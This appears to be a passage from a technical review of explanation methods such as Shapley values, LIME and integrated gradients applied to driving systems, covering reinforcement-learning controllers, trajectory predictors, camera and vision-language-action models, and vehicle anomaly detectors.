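Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour (the action it takes), the outcome (the total reward it goes on to receive) and a prediction of that total. They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The car loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, although the left-hand route is equally long. At the second junction, only a left turn leads to the destination.

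For the behaviour at the first junction, the arrow and the distance each get 0.25, because together they raise the probability of a right turn from 0.5, its average over the two junctions, to 1. For the outcome, both get zero, because the car collects 8 points whichever way it turns. A feature can therefore fully determine an action without affecting how well the drive goes. At the second junction, the correct turn yields 9 points and a random one 4 on average, so the arrow and the distance each get 2.5 for the outcome.

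Beechey and colleagues place Liessner and colleagues' paper among those that explain only behaviour. DDPG also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. Computing SHAP values for the critic would explain its predictions, which is different from explaining behaviour or outcomes. Beechey and colleagues demonstrate the difference with noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted result is always zero and no square gets any credit, even when the agent must block a winning line. Their outcome values give the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line.

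Outcome values take a lot of computation because each one requires the agent to act with some of its inputs hidden and then continue to the end. Seven inputs give 128 possible sets for every moment of the drive. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing the values directly would mean solving a separate learning problem for every combination of situation and feature set. Their method, FastSVERL, trains one network to estimate the expected reward for all these combinations and another to output the Shapley values. Even then, an outcome value would not show which of the speed controller's four penalties had changed. That would require splitting the reward into its parts, which is a separate line of research called reward decomposition.

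The purpose of an action becomes a bigger question as controllers take on more tasks. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) describes speed controllers that also handle traffic lights, including deciding what to do at amber. Their reward covers safety, distance to the car ahead, signals, speed limits, comfort and the difference between accelerating and braking, so a single braking action could serve several of these aims.

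Recent uses of SHAP on learned policies still mostly explain actions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) studies an industrial compressed-air system and combines explanations of single decisions with averages over many inputs and plots of how each SHAP value varies with its input. For the speed controller, such plots could show whether the effect of the limit levels off at high values. *ReShap* (2026) computes SHAP values for every situation a policy encounters and also fits decision trees and regressions that imitate the policy. A tree contains thresholds and combinations of conditions, so it can distinguish AND from OR if it imitates the policy accurately.

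The usual tests of explanations have the same limitation. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for explaining agents, including LIME and several forms of SHAP. It measures fidelity by hiding or altering the features that a method ranks as important and checking how much the agent's action changes. At the first junction in the road-sign example, an explanation that credited the sign would pass this test, although the sign made no difference to the length of the trip.

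## Predicting where road users will go: do the models use other vehicles and pedestrians?

Trajectory prediction models forecast the path of one road user, the target, in a scene with others, its neighbours. Around 2020, the leading models included modules for how road users influence one another, and their developers partly credited these modules for the models' accuracy. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested that claim with Shapley values in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They found that on three standard datasets, the models relied on the target's own past movement and gained almost nothing from information about its neighbours. The average errors that researchers usually report had not revealed this.

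### Attributing the error instead of the path

Most of these predictors have three networks. One summarises the target's past movement, and another summarises its relation to each neighbour. The third uses these summaries to predict the target's path, usually giving several possible paths because a car near a junction, for example, may turn or go straight on.

As the single number to explain, Makansi and colleagues chose the prediction error. The features are the target's past and each of its neighbours, and the value of a set $S$ of features is

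$$v(S)=L(\hat y_S,\,y),$$

where $\hat y_S$ is the prediction from the features in $S$, $y$ is the path that the target really took, and $L$ measures the error. A positive attribution means that the feature lowers the error.

The attribution therefore measures how much a neighbour improves the model's accuracy, which can differ from how strongly the model reacts to it. For example, if adding a neighbour shifts the predicted path from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it, the prediction moves by two metres but the error stays the same, so the neighbour's attribution is zero. The calculation also requires the true path, so engineers can do it only after the event.

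The other choice was how to make a neighbour absent. Setting its coordinates to zero would place a phantom road user somewhere in the scene. Makansi and colleagues instead used the fact that these models treat a scene as a graph, with an edge from each neighbour to the target. A typical model averages the edges' summaries $E_j$:

$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_j A_j E_j}{\sum_j A_j}.$$

$A_j$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ has an edge to the target and 0 otherwise. Cutting the edge sets $A_j$ to 0, which removes the neighbour from both sums. The target's own past has no edge to cut, so its baseline is a target that stands still.

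Neighbours differ from scene to scene, and most of them are irrelevant most of the time, so a plain average would bury the few that matter. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the highest attribution among the neighbours in each scene and average these maxima over the dataset:

$$\text{social interaction score}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_j \phi_j\Bigr].$$

If the three neighbours in one scene get 0.3, 0 and −0.1, and the two in another scene both get 0, the score is 0.15. The average over all five neighbours would be only 0.04.

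Makansi and colleagues also added a random neighbour to each scene, taken from another scene or another time. This neighbour had no influence on the target, so with a sound model its attribution should be near zero and those of real neighbours should be higher. The test is imperfect because a random pedestrian may end up in the target's path, where the model should react to it. The researchers suggest keeping random neighbours at a distance.

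### Pedestrians, cars and basketball players

The study covered the published predictors Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type, such as pedestrians, into a single node. Makansi and colleagues built a variant, Trajectron++Edge, with a separate edge for each neighbour and a deeper network for past movement.

Three of the datasets were standard benchmarks. ETH-UCY contains 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) has over 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others on a university campus. nuScenes has more than 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The fourth dataset, SportVU, records the players and the ball in professional basketball games, where each player's movement depends on the others.

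On all three benchmarks, the target's past trajectory had by far the largest attribution, and the social interaction score was close to zero. Real neighbours scored almost the same as random ones. On SportVU, the past trajectory still had the largest attribution, but neighbours clearly contributed, and real players scored well above random ones. Trajectron++Edge had the highest social interaction score there, while PECNet relied mostly on the past trajectory.

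In one basketball counter-attack, Trajectron++Edge relied mainly on three players and the ball, and little on the target's own past movement. Another player, running in the opposite direction to the target, had a negative attribution, meaning that including that player made the prediction worse.

### The check without neighbours

An ablation removes part of a system and measures what changes. Makansi and colleagues cut all the edges at once and compared the errors. They calculated each predicted path's average distance from the true path and used the smallest of these averages, called the minimum average error. Each cell gives the error with neighbours, then without them.

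| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

PECNet's errors on SDD are in pixels and Trajectron++'s are in metres, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. Without neighbours, Trajectron++'s error stays at 0.49 m on nuScenes but rises by 36% on SportVU.

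The ablation supports the Shapley result and is a useful check because it does not depend on Shapley's weighting. When features are added in random order, a given neighbour is added before the target's past half of the time, so half of the weight in its Shapley value falls on artificial scenes in which the target appears to be standing still. The ablation keeps the past intact and directly measures whether the neighbours improve a normal prediction.

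However, the ablation measures only the net effect of all neighbours, so the error would also stay the same if some neighbours helped and others did equal harm. The social interaction score uses only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so a score near zero makes such cancellation unlikely. It is also evidence against the models reacting to neighbours at random, because some neighbour would then often have helped by luck and raised the score.

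Shapley values also show which neighbours mattered in a particular scene. Removing neighbours one at a time takes less computation, but it can miss neighbours whose effects overlap. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) give the example of two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Removing either one changes nothing, as with the two reasons to brake in the earlier example, but Shapley values would credit both.

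If a model was trained on busy scenes, cutting its edges may raise the error just because an empty scene is unfamiliar. Training a new model without neighbours avoids this problem. Makansi and colleagues did so for Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY in the 2022 conference version of the paper, and the average error was 0.30 with or without neighbours. In one of the five scenes, removing neighbours lowered the error from 0.61 to 0.58. For basketball, they replaced players with random ones from other games instead of removing them, and reached the same conclusions. Some of the 36% rise may still come from unfamiliar scenes.

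### What a value near zero means

Makansi and colleagues relate their attributions to a test of causality that Clive Granger proposed in 1969. In that test, one series of events influences another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what all other available information allows. The inference depends on three conditions:

- Influences take time to act.
- No hidden common cause affects both series.
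- The predictor makes the best possible use of its information.

The second condition can easily fail in traffic. Suppose two cars brake for a red light that is missing from the model's input, and one brakes slightly earlier. The first car's braking helps predict the second's, so the first car gets a positive attribution even though it didn't influence the second.

The third condition fails whenever a model has not learned to use an influence. An attribution near zero can therefore mean either that the neighbour had no influence or that the model missed it. Makansi and colleagues say that a near-zero value can be called a failure of the model only if the influence is already known to exist. The target's own past may also carry the same information. If a car began to slow for a pedestrian a second ago, its speed already reflects much of the pedestrian's effect.

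Both explanations probably apply to the benchmarks. Most pedestrians in ETH-UCY walk steadily towards their destinations, and Makansi and colleagues note that a simple linear filter predicts most of them well. Few scenes require a model of interaction, whereas basketball players interact constantly. The same designs used neighbours once they were trained on basketball, so their failure to do so on the benchmarks seems to come more from the data than from the designs. Averaging the scores over scenes adds to the uncertainty. If a neighbour lowers the error by 1 in one scene out of a hundred and has no effect in the others, its score is 0.01, even though that scene may be the one that matters for safety.

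A simulator can show how much each neighbour really influences the target. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds, then removed one neighbour at a time and reran each scene to measure that neighbour's true effect on the target. They compared this effect with the change in six predictors' outputs when the same neighbour was removed. The predictors' average error in estimating the effect was between 0.02 and 0.05 for neighbours without influence, and between 0.35 and 0.72 for neighbours who influenced the target only through someone else. The strongest predictor tended to underestimate real influences, especially indirect ones.

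The low error for irrelevant neighbours is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that ignored everybody would have zero error there. The underestimates are more informative, because the neighbours did have an influence in those scenes and the model failed to respond enough.

### Newer predictors react to neighbours, not always for good reasons

Roelofs and colleagues had already found a different fault in the predictors of 2022, whose predictions changed when irrelevant road users were removed. They asked people to mark which road users affected the recording car in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of driving scenes. Five people labelled each scene, and one vote was enough to count a road user as relevant, but only 13% qualified on average. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the others, the average error barely changed; for the predictor MultiPath++ it went from 0.376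 to 0.395 metres. Errors in single scenes changed much more, in both directions. The typical change was 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model, and MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes.

Rahimi and colleagues object that some of these reactions may have been justified. The labellers were told not to trace chains of influence, such as the first car in a queue making the fifth one brake. They also judged road users one at a time, while the test removed them in groups. In Rahimi and colleagues' simulations, the target often changed its path when more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours disappeared together.

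In *Super Agents and Confounders*, the most direct successor to the 2021 study, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (April 2026) computed Shapley values of the error for five newer predictors. They then compared the error when the input included all neighbours, only those whose attributions were helpful, or none. The table gives the minimum average error in each case.

| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
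|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

All five models do worse without neighbours, so the 2021 finding does not fully apply to them. They do 6% to 8% worse on nuScenes and 24% to 28% worse on Waymo. Jost and colleagues stress that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. Their figures support this mainly for nuScenes, where harmful neighbours undo about half or more of the benefit from helpful ones. For MTR and EDA, they undo about 3%.

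The middle column also makes the helpful neighbours look more useful than they are, because Jost and colleagues picked them using the true path. Even if neighbours changed the prediction at random, roughly half of the changes would improve it, and keeping only those would lower the error. The column therefore shows how much error the harmful reactions add in hindsight, but no real system could reach that accuracy by the same selection, since it would not know the true path in advance.

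Which neighbours help a model seems to depend largely on chance in training. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points. A single trained model was consistent about which neighbours helped, but the five models agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. An attribution for one neighbour may therefore reflect a quirk of one trained network more than the traffic. In MTR, the neighbours that people had labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful.

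The new models did better in another of their tests. Removing the relevant neighbours changed MTR's error by 62% on average, and removing all the irrelevant ones changed it by 13%. For EDA the figures were 73% and 17%. For the models of Roelofs and colleagues, the two removals had almost the same effect, 0.145 against 0.131 metres. The experiments differ in other ways, but MTR and EDA seem to respond more selectively to relevant neighbours, though their responses do not reliably improve the prediction.

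Developers have tried to make models more selective about which neighbours they use. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a predictor with a separate network that estimates which neighbours have a causal influence and suppresses information from the rest. Jost and colleagues added a module that compresses the information about neighbours before the model uses it. On their main Waymo test, the module lowered MTR's error from 0.673 to 0.664 but raised BeTop's from 0.988 to 1.018. Separately trained versions of MTR still differed in which neighbours helped their predictions.

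Neighbours can also help a model for reasons unrelated to interaction. Roelofs and colleagues found scenes in which deleting irrelevant cars led a model to predict paths that broke the rules of the road layout. They suspect that the models partly infer where the road is from the cars on it, even though the input includes a map. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, observed something similar in models that drive a simulated car. The models left the road more often and made less progress when every other vehicle was removed, even though this should make driving easier. More training data reduced the problem without removing it. The same cause may explain part of the increase in error in the "None" column above.

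Jeon and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from a network's internal activity. Before collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid hitting it. When they altered the internal activity to represent a different future position for a neighbouring vehicle, the car's plan, read with another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model that imitates human drivers and in 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning. The plan therefore depended on what the network represented about the neighbour in most of these cases, and the trouble before collisions was partly that the signal became clear too late, which an attribution averaged over a whole dataset would not reveal.

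### Datasets with more interaction

nuScenes still seems to offer models little reason to learn about interaction. *Poly-Autoregressive Prediction for Modeling Interactions* (2025) compares a predictor that handles three road users with one that handles ten and reports similar accuracy on nuScenes. The suggested explanation is that only the car in front and one in the next lane matter much, especially in such a simple dataset.

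The pedestrian benchmarks ETH-UCY and SDD also remain in use. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, calls them essential for fair comparison between studies, and *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) reports results on both for a new predictor of social behaviour. However, a low error on these datasets is poor evidence that a model accounts for interaction.

Neighbours may still help there. In *Who Walks With You Matters*, Zou, Wong and colleagues (2024) built a pedestrian predictor that treats a person's companions separately from strangers. Disabling both of its neighbour modules raised the error at the end of the path by up to 58.6%. Disabling only the companion module raised it even more, so a model with information about strangers did worse than one with no information about neighbours. The 58.6% therefore can't be a simple measure of how much neighbours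 improve a prediction.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving*, argue that routine behaviour dominates nuScenes, Waymo and similar datasets. They searched five existing datasets, including Waymo, for vehicles whose paths came close in space and time, and extracted 7.31 million segments of vehicles following, merging, crossing or meeting head-on. The total depends on their distance and time thresholds and includes ordinary car-following. But the labels would let researchers compute a social interaction score for merging or crossing alone, where a value near zero would be much harder to attribute to a lack of interaction in the data.

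## Explaining camera images by pixels or by objects

The trajectory predictors received a list of road users, so each neighbour could be treated as a feature. A camera model receives only pixels, and changing any one of them barely changes the output. An explanation can still score every pixel and show the scores as a heatmap, or it can score larger features, such as LIME's superpixels or whole vehicles and traffic lights.

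Hiding a feature is also harder in a photograph. Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting an edge in a graph, but hiding a van means painting over it. The network then processes a street with a grey rectangle, unlike anything in its training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing van or the rectangle.

### Four explanations of three small driving models

*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared pixel scores with object scores. Its dataset has 500 clips of two consecutive frames, each labelled with whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are available. With a solid line on the left and a row of vehicles on the right, for example, only accelerating is available. Labels that recorded what the driver did would have counted other reasonable choices as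 errors.

The researchers trained three end-to-end networks. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process each frame with an image network of 18 or 50 layers, then combine the frames with a recurrent network. 3D-CNN uses filters that span both frames. The same group had introduced the dataset a year earlier. In *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2023) used only 300 clips for training and 100 for testing.

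The 2023 paper also introduced the object method. It covers one object's bounding box with grey, runs the model again and takes the size of the change as the object's score:

$$g(O_i)=\bigl|f(x)-f(x_{O_i})\bigr|,$$

where $x_{O_i}$ is the input with object $O_i$ hidden. The boxes come from the dataset's annotations.

The 2024 study compared this method with three that score pixels. Saliency takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser heatmap. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar x$ to the real one:

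$$(x-\bar x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha .$$

Zhang and colleagues tested neither LIME nor SHAP. Of the methods they compared, integrated gradients is the most similar to SHAP, because it extends the Shapley value to features that appear gradually instead of all at once. Like SHAP values, its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

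### Testing fidelity and persuasiveness

The study's fidelity test hides the parts of the image that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's three answers change. It compares the answers before and after using the F1 score, averaged over the three actions. The score is 1 if all the answers stay the same, and a lower score means higher fidelity.

Masking a lorry hides far more of the image than masking a few hundred pixels, so Zhang and colleagues compared methods only at equal masked area. If an image's top three objects cover 23% of it, the pixel methods also hide their top 23% of pixels. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the object results and calculated the area under each method's curve from 1% to 60% masked, because the objects never covered more than 60%.

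The researchers also tested persuasiveness, meaning how well people understand and agree with an explanation. Five licensed drivers rated heatmaps from 1 to 5, with at least three of them judging each clip. In another test, the drivers saw only the parts of an image that an explanation ranked highest and judged which actions were available. The researchers compared these answers with the ones the drivers gave for the whole image.

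Each cell below gives the area under the fidelity curve, where lower is better, and then the average rating, where higher is better.

| Method | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 30.94; 4.20 | 40.01; 3.52 | 33.41; 3.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10; 3.25 | 47.30; 2.91 | 38.64; 3.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01; 3.31 | 42.18; 2.74 | 38.97; 3.17 |
| Saliency | 44.27; 3.43 | 46.37; 2.99 | 39.37; 3.24 |

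Object masking did best on both measures for every model, but its lead in fidelity varies. Dividing each area by the 59 percentage points it covers gives the average agreement, where lower is better. Object masking's lead is small for LRCN-18 (0.52, against 0.54 for integrated gradients) and larger for 3D-CNN (0.57, against 0.65 for the best pixel method).

The test also favours object masking. The method ranks objects by how much the answers change when a grey box hides them, and the test hides the top-ranked objects and measures the same change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method and the test fit together naturally. Masks of equal area also differ in shape, since one method hides whole rectangles and another may hide scattered specks. The study has no control with random boxes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the grey itself.

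In one test of persuasiveness, participants clearly preferred the object heatmaps, which scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than the best pixel heatmaps. In the other, where participants judged partial images, the object heatmaps led by only 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, and all twelve combinations of method and model fell between 71.9% and 75.7%. The object heatmaps were therefore hardly better at picking out what a driver needs to see. Even the preference for them is tentative, because there were only five participants.

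The preference may be partly due to box size. Nearby vehicles have large boxes, and hiding a large box tends to change the output more, whatever is in it. Nearby vehicles also tend to matter most to a driver, so the scores can look sensible partly because they track box size. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using LIME to explain models that received a list of objects instead of an image. Eight participants found these explanations slightly more persuasive on average than those from object masking. This suggests that size is not the only reason, although the two sets of explanations were also for different models.

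### Masks that leave traces

In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025), of the dashcam company Nexar, compared three kinds of mask for hiding objects from models that answer questions about images. Goldshmidt found that a mask cut exactly to an object's outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model can often still recognise the object. A rectangular mask removes the silhouette but may also cover neighbouring objects. The third kind is a rectangle that leaves the neighbours visible.

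GPT-4o wrote a question about each of a set of everyday photographs and named the object needed to answer it. When GPT-4o was also the model being explained, the explanation ranked that object first in 61% of cases with the third mask, 58% with the exact outline and 53% with the full rectangle. The object ranked first least often with the full rectangle, even though that mask changed the model's answers most. This is a reason for caution about fidelity tests that reward large changes in output.

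Other fills have their own drawbacks. In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) found that solid colours such as black disrupted video models so much that the models failed to recognise the action whichever region was hidden, so the researchers used blur instead.

The most realistic option is to have an image generator fill in the background. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on driving scenes. Five people rated the results from 1 to 5, and the tools averaged 3.40, 3.65 and 4.61. The highest-rated tool also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still checked every edit and discarded some, for instance when the red glow of a tail light remained after the vehicle had been removed. A filled-in road is also a guess, because no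 one knows what was behind the vehicle.

### From one hidden object to a Shapley value

Masking one object at a time gives one of the many terms that make up a Shapley value. Without the absolute value, the object score is

$$f(x)-f(x_{O_i})=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

the change in output when object $i$ joins all the others. With $M$ objects, the Shapley formula gives this term a weight of $1/M$. For ten objects, nine tenths of the weight therefore goes to scenes in which at least one other object is hidden too.

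Those other scenes matter when several objects have the same effect, like the two pedestrians blocking a car's path. Suppose the model's score for "steering right is available" is 0 if any of three vans is visible and 1 if none is. Object masking gives each van an importance of 0, while each van's Shapley value is −1/3. Object masking also discards the sign, so an object that makes an action available looks the same as one that rules it out.

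Calculating exact Shapley values for ten objects takes 1,024 runs of the model, compared with 11 for masking the objects one at a time. The calculation also hides half of the other objects on average, and many of the resulting images show streets full of grey boxes. Masking one object at a time produces images that are much closer to real ones.

Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP combines the two approaches by masking each object separately and then masking a random sample of combinations. Goldshmidt reports a correlation of over 90% between one-at-a-time scores and full Shapley values, so masking one object at a time may be good enough for many images. But the average correlation can be high even if this simpler method fails in scenes like the one with three vans.

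### Does LIME work on consecutive frames?

Zhang and colleagues state that LIME cannot explain their driving models because it hides patches of pixels. Their models take two frames, and the same object is easier to find in both than the same patch. Their 2023 paper, however, describes LIME as applicable to any model.

The 2024 claim is too strong. Gaya-Morey and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP on networks that recognise human actions in video, and they needed to change only how they formed the superpixels. They grouped similar pixels within and across frames, which gave about 200 regions per video, and then hid random sets of regions in 1,000 copies of the video. Their video version of LIME did best on two common fidelity measures. One network took 8 frames and the other two took 80, so the methods should also work with two frames.

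LIME also doesn't need patches, because the user chooses the features. Zhang and colleagues could have used their object boxes as features, hidden random sets of boxes in both frames, and fitted LIME's or KernelSHAP's linear model to the outputs. They could then have compared both methods in the same equal-area test.

LIME is difficult to apply to video, however. *STAA* (2024) describes a simpler approach in which LIME explains selected frames separately. But if a driving model compares two frames, hiding a car in only one of them would make it seem to appear or vanish. Hiding a region across frames avoids this, but the region has to follow the car. Gaya-Morey and colleagues note that tracking regions from the first frame fails for objects that enter later, which happens constantly on a road. *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (2019) adds that LIME's segmentation and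 random sampling make its image explanations unstable, and expects the same for video.

### Why a convincing explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is persuasive if it matches a person's view of the scene and faithful if it matches the model's behaviour. If a model has learned to brake for a reflection on the windscreen, a faithful heatmap will highlight the reflection, and people will probably rate the heatmap badly. A heatmap that highlights the car ahead will look better to them but hide the model's fault.

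Among the pixel methods in the table above, participants rated saliency highest for all three models, yet it had the lowest fidelity for two of them. The differences in rating are small, but they suggest that participants' ratings and fidelity can rank the methods differently.

Object heatmaps are also risky because they can highlight only what someone has labelled as an object. The reflection has no box, so it can't get a score. The colours would fall neatly on cars, lanes and traffic lights even if the network were untrained.

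Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to detect explanations that look right regardless of the model. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels, but they have no connection to what the images show, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

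Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps barely changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions changed almost as soon as the last layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap, so someone judging by eye could have taken it for a valid explanation.

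These findings are sometimes applied too broadly. Grad-CAM passed the tests, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, yet *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites the findings as a reason to distrust explanations computed after the decision, naming Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME as examples. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that explanations from a version of SHAP that works backwards through the network's layers also change when the network's weights are randomized.

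*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the tests' results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. Researchers still use the original tests, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing them is a weak requirement, because it shows only that a heatmap depends on the model.

A more direct check is to hide a highlighted region and see whether the output changes. Shi, Li and colleagues did this in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* for a camera model that chooses between going forward, stopping and turning left or right. Some regions highlighted by existing methods mattered little, since covering them with grey hardly lowered the score for the chosen action and sometimes raised it.

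### Driving models that also use language

Many recent driving models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output a driving path, often with a written reason. Few researchers seem to have applied LIME or SHAP to them. *TuringPAI* (2026), which describes such a model with seven camera views, calls attribution maps "less explored" for these models. It uses integrated gradients and compares heatmaps from two versions of the model by eye. Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP paper has only one driving example, a car crash.

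Shapley values could answer a new question about these models, namely whether they use the image at all. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, studied this for general vision-language models. Asked about the colour of a banana that is not yellow, a model may still answer "yellow". Their features are the words of the question and patches of the image, and the value of a set $S$ is

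$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's distribution of answers given only the text, $p_S$ is its distribution given the features in $S$, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. A feature with a positive attribution moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combined these attributions into one score per answer and used it to sort the answers of nine models into ten equal groups. Accuracy fell from 96% in the group with the least pull towards the text-only answer to 15% in the group with the most. The benchmark was designed to expose this bias, but on ordinary images the expected answer is usually correct, so a high score would be weaker evidence of a mistake.

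The same question arises for driving because the text often includes the car's recent motion. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that receives one front-camera image and a text prompt with the last three seconds of motion. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, or shuffled its parts. Some of these changes had little effect on the driving, while others strongly affected safety in simulation. Shapley values could show how much the motion history and each visible object contribute to the model's output in a given scene. Makansi and colleagues did something similar for trajectory predictors.

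Written reasons need the same fidelity tests as attribution heatmaps, though a sentence such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" may be more persuasive than a heatmap. Patapati and colleagues argue that a model which produces its action and its reason in the same pass avoids any mismatch between them. Manalu and colleagues tested this assumption on four driving models by changing the meaning of the written reasoning before the model produced its path. The path changed much less than when they blanked out the cameras.

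## Detecting faulty or malicious vehicles: how stable the two methods are

Connected cars broadcast radio messages giving their position and speed so that nearby cars can react in time. A broken sensor or an attacker can put false values into these messages, so researchers train classifiers to detect vehicles that behave abnormally. These detectors take only a handful of numbers as input, so LIME and SHAP avoid the problems with superpixels and masks. This makes them a good case for testing whether either method gives the same explanation when run again. *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah, 2024) examined this question as part of a comparison of the two methods.

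### Six measures on two datasets

VeReMi is a public dataset of message logs from simulated traffic. Nazat and colleagues used 993,834 samples. About two thirds were normal, and the rest came from five types of attacker. Each sample has six features, which give the vehicle's position and speed along three axes. Their second dataset, Sensor, has 10,000 samples with ten features, such as speed, lane, the time gap to the vehicle ahead and the order of incoming messages. A vehicle counts as normal if its values stay within fixed ranges, for example 50 to 90 mph for speed.

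The researchers trained six kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, AdaBoost, a small neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. They explained both single samples and whole models. For the latter, they averaged the size of each feature's LIME attributions over many samples, and did much the same with SHAP. They then applied six measures:

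- Descriptive accuracy is the fall in a model's accuracy after the researchers remove the top-ranked features and train it again. A larger fall counts in the explanation's favour.
- Sparsity is high when a few features dominate. The researchers scaled the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, computed the share of features at or below each threshold, and took the area under that curve.
- Stability is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs, $|T_i\cap T_j|/k$, where $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of the top $k$ features in two runs. The researchers ran each method three times.
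- Efficiency is running time, on which LIME usually did better.
- Robustness is resistance to deliberate deception, and a capable attacker can deceive both methods.
- Completeness is the share of samples whose predicted class flips when the researchers push the top five features through their range. It has nothing to do with attributions adding up, which is what "complete" meant in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

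The table shows the results for three of the measures. The stability and sparsity figures are averages over the six models.

| Measure | VeReMi, SHAP | VeReMi, LIME | Sensor, SHAP | Sensor, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, whole model | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Stability, single sample | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Completeness, normal samples | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
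| Completeness, abnormal samples | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

SHAP was more stable than LIME on both datasets. Across the 24 comparisons for individual models, SHAP scored higher in 12, LIME scored higher in 3, and they tied in 9. Neither method explained every sample fully.

Nazat and colleagues report that SHAP has better descriptive accuracy than LIME on the VeReMi dataset. On the Sensor dataset, they rate LIME higher in their introduction but describe the two methods as almost equal in their results.

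### What these scores support

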